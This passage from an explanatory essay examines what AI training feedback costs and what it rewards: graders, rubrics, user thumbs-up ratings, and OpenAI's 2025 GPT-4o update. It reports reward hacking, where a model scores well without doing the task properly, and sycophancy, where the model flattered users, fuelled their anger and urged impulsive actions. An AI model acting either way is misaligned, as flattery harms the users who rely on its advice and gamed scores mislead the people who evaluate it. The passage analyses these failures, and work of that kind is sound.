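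Barber and Denain's interviewees put most such tasks at $200 to $2,000. The software around a task costs extra. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, puts a replica website for practice at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds. But a grader can be reused. If the grader in a $1,000 task scores 1,000 attempts, the human work costs $1 per attempt, and that figure falls further when the developer uses the task to train its next model. Paying an expert $10 to judge each attempt would cost $10,000, and the expert would have to start again for every new model.

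This explains much of the preference for checkable work. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs focus heavily on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and expected rapid growth in office tasks such as filing expenses and updating customer records. An assistant that handles expenses can earn money for its developer, so buyers might favour such tasks even if advice on family quarrels were just as easy to grade.

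Chinese buyers have also shifted from simple labels to tasks, practice environments and automatic checkers, according to *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Suppliers can ask 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for one record of how a user behaved in an app.

Tasks that can be checked automatically may still have faulty checks. Huxiu also reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, and that 59.4% of the 138 problems examined had substantial faults. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. One said that many solutions might pass a program's tests even though some are better engineered than others. Unit tests don't reward code for being easy for other programmers to understand unless somebody finds a way to measure that.

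Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* gives a rough picture of which occupations have public tests. It matches 29 benchmarks to the US government's list of 923 occupations, and counts an occupation as covered if at least five test prompts match one of its tasks. The benchmarks cover 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners and 9 of 62 in education and libraries. Tasks in occupations with larger total wages are more likely to have tests.

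The map covers 10 of 14 community service occupations, so it doesn't support the simple claim that developers ignore caring work. Mercor calls the results provisional, and it chose benchmarks partly for their economic relevance, which makes a link with wages less surprising. The benchmarks are tests, and developers may pay for quite different training data.

### A rubric for a museum exhibit

Rubrics extend this kind of training to requests that have no single right answer. Someone writes the criteria for a prompt, often with a weight for each. The model being trained then writes several answers, and a language model checks each one against the criteria. The weighted total becomes the reward. Like a set of unit tests, a rubric works for any number of answers.

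Lambert reproduces an example in which a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition called "Mysteries of the Ancient World". The rubric has five hard rules: the answer must list exactly five artefacts, choose them from different cultures and periods, describe each one's historical significance, describe its mysterious aspects, and convey intrigue. Five lower-priority principles cover clear and accurate communication, concision, engaging language, thoughtful selection and consistent style.

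None of the ten criteria mentions who owns the artefacts. Suppose two answers list the same five objects, and one adds a note that a country wants one of them back because colonial soldiers looted it. Many curators would want to know this before planning an exhibition. Both answers satisfy the hard rules, but a strict judge might decide the note breaks the principle against irrelevant detail. If each criterion counts equally, the answer with the note then scores 9 and the other scores 10. Under GRPO, if all the other attempts also score 10, the answer with the note has a negative advantage, so training makes such notes less likely.

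This example shows how a rubric can omit a value, but Lambert includes the rubric to show the format, so it is weak evidence of how often that happens. Cost doesn't explain the gap well, since an eleventh criterion would take one sentence. But somebody would have to think of it, and the judge would need to know which objects are in dispute. A language model often drafts the criteria, as with Skywork's guidelines, so whether ownership comes up may depend on that model.

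### Rubrics that require care

Other rubrics do include safety and care. In a template for science questions in Lambert's book, the model that writes the rubric must include "essential" criteria, which can cover safety checks. An answer that misses one of these is invalid. Essential, important and optional criteria carry weights from 1 to 5, while "pitfall" criteria, which penalize common mistakes, subtract only 1 or 2 points. A value can therefore count for more if the rubric's author phrases it as a requirement than as a mistake to avoid.

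The best-known counterexample is HealthBench, a test of health advice that OpenAI released in 2025. 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria for judging answers in 5,000 health conversations. Answers can gain points for sending a person to emergency care, asking about a missing symptom or admitting uncertainty, and lose points for dangerous advice. A developer who used such criteria as a training reward would encourage the model to be careful.

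If each criterion took an expert ten minutes at $180 an hour, the wages would come to about $1.5 million. A large company can afford this, and the spending is easier to justify in medicine because doctors broadly agree on when chest pain is an emergency, and a mistake could kill someone. No comparable profession could settle how bluntly someone should criticise a colleague's report. Rubrics can also express answers to questions like this, as in the criteria OpenAI collected from the public for CoVal, but the developer then has to decide what to do when the criteria conflict.

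### Free ratings from users

Judgements from users cost less than judgements from any vendor's annotators. A chatbot company can put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under every answer, or occasionally show users two answers and ask which is better. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025. If one in a thousand had clicked a button once a week, OpenAI would have received 500,000 judgements a week, which is the most that Lambert's contract could buy over its full six weeks.

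Cai and Li (2025) point out in *Users as Annotators* that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, while hired annotators may not know the subject. But nobody pays users to be careful, and a company can't easily slip in control questions with known answers.

Cai and Li propose a way to find the careful ones. The company shows each user pairs of answers from a stronger and a weaker model. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's answer with probability $p$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ prefers it with probability

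$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

With $p = 0.7$, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time, a half-attentive user 60%, and someone clicking at random 50%. The company estimates each user's attentiveness from their past choices and trains only on labels from attentive users.

At least in its simplest version, the method assumes that attentive users all prefer the stronger model at the same average rate. Someone who reads every answer closely but often prefers the weaker model's gentler tone might choose each model half the time. Their choices would look like random clicking, so the filter would remove their labels. The filter also can't help when attentive users reward something that is bad for them.

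### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into that problem with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which it released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

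OpenAI says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with other changes, including some meant to make better use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. OpenAI calls this explanation an early assessment.

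An example with invented numbers shows how an extra signal can have this effect, since OpenAI hasn't published the real weights. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main signal and 2 points higher on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the flattering answer's total is lower by $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$ points. At 40% of the weight, its total is 0.2 points higher, so training now rewards flattery even though its score on the main signal hasn't changed.

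OpenAI also had better evidence before the release. Some of its expert testers had reported that the new model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. The automated tests looked good, and a small number of users in a trial seemed to like the model. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

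OpenAI had already paid for the experts' opinions but gave more weight to the ratings and usage data it got for free, so the price of human judgement doesn't explain this decision. The free feedback had an advantage at this stage because it was numerical and plentiful, while the experts could offer only an impression.

OpenAI promised several changes, most of which require more paid human time. It would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was an impression and the user trials looked good. It would also add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the company would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when collecting and using feedback.

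### Approval now and benefit later

A click records how a user felt within seconds of reading an answer. If someone asks whether to leave his job after an argument with his manager, and the model's answer is to trust his instincts and resign, he may well click thumbs-up. Whether the advice was good depends on what happens over the next few months, and by then he has no reason to change his rating.

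To find out, the company would have to contact him later, with his consent, and ask how things went. Many people wouldn't reply, and those who did might differ from the rest. Because he might have resigned anyway, the company would also need a comparison group that had used a different version of the model. Even then, it would be hard to tell which of the hundreds of answers he had read in the meantime had affected the outcome.

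A company could afford such a study to test a whole model. Suppose 50% of users of the old version later say its advice helped them, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 53% among users of the new version. It would need about 4,350 replies from each group. At $5 a reply, the total would be about $43,500, less than a tenth of the price of that contract. The delay would be a bigger problem, because a company that releases a new version every few months would often get the results after it had replaced the model.

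Measuring later benefit costs far more when the results are used as training data, because the study would provide one number for each version of the model, while reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer. A company could train a reward model to predict long-term outcomes from early signs, such as whether people come back. But people may come back because a chatbot helps them or because it flatters them, and the company can only find out which through the slow, expensive follow-up.
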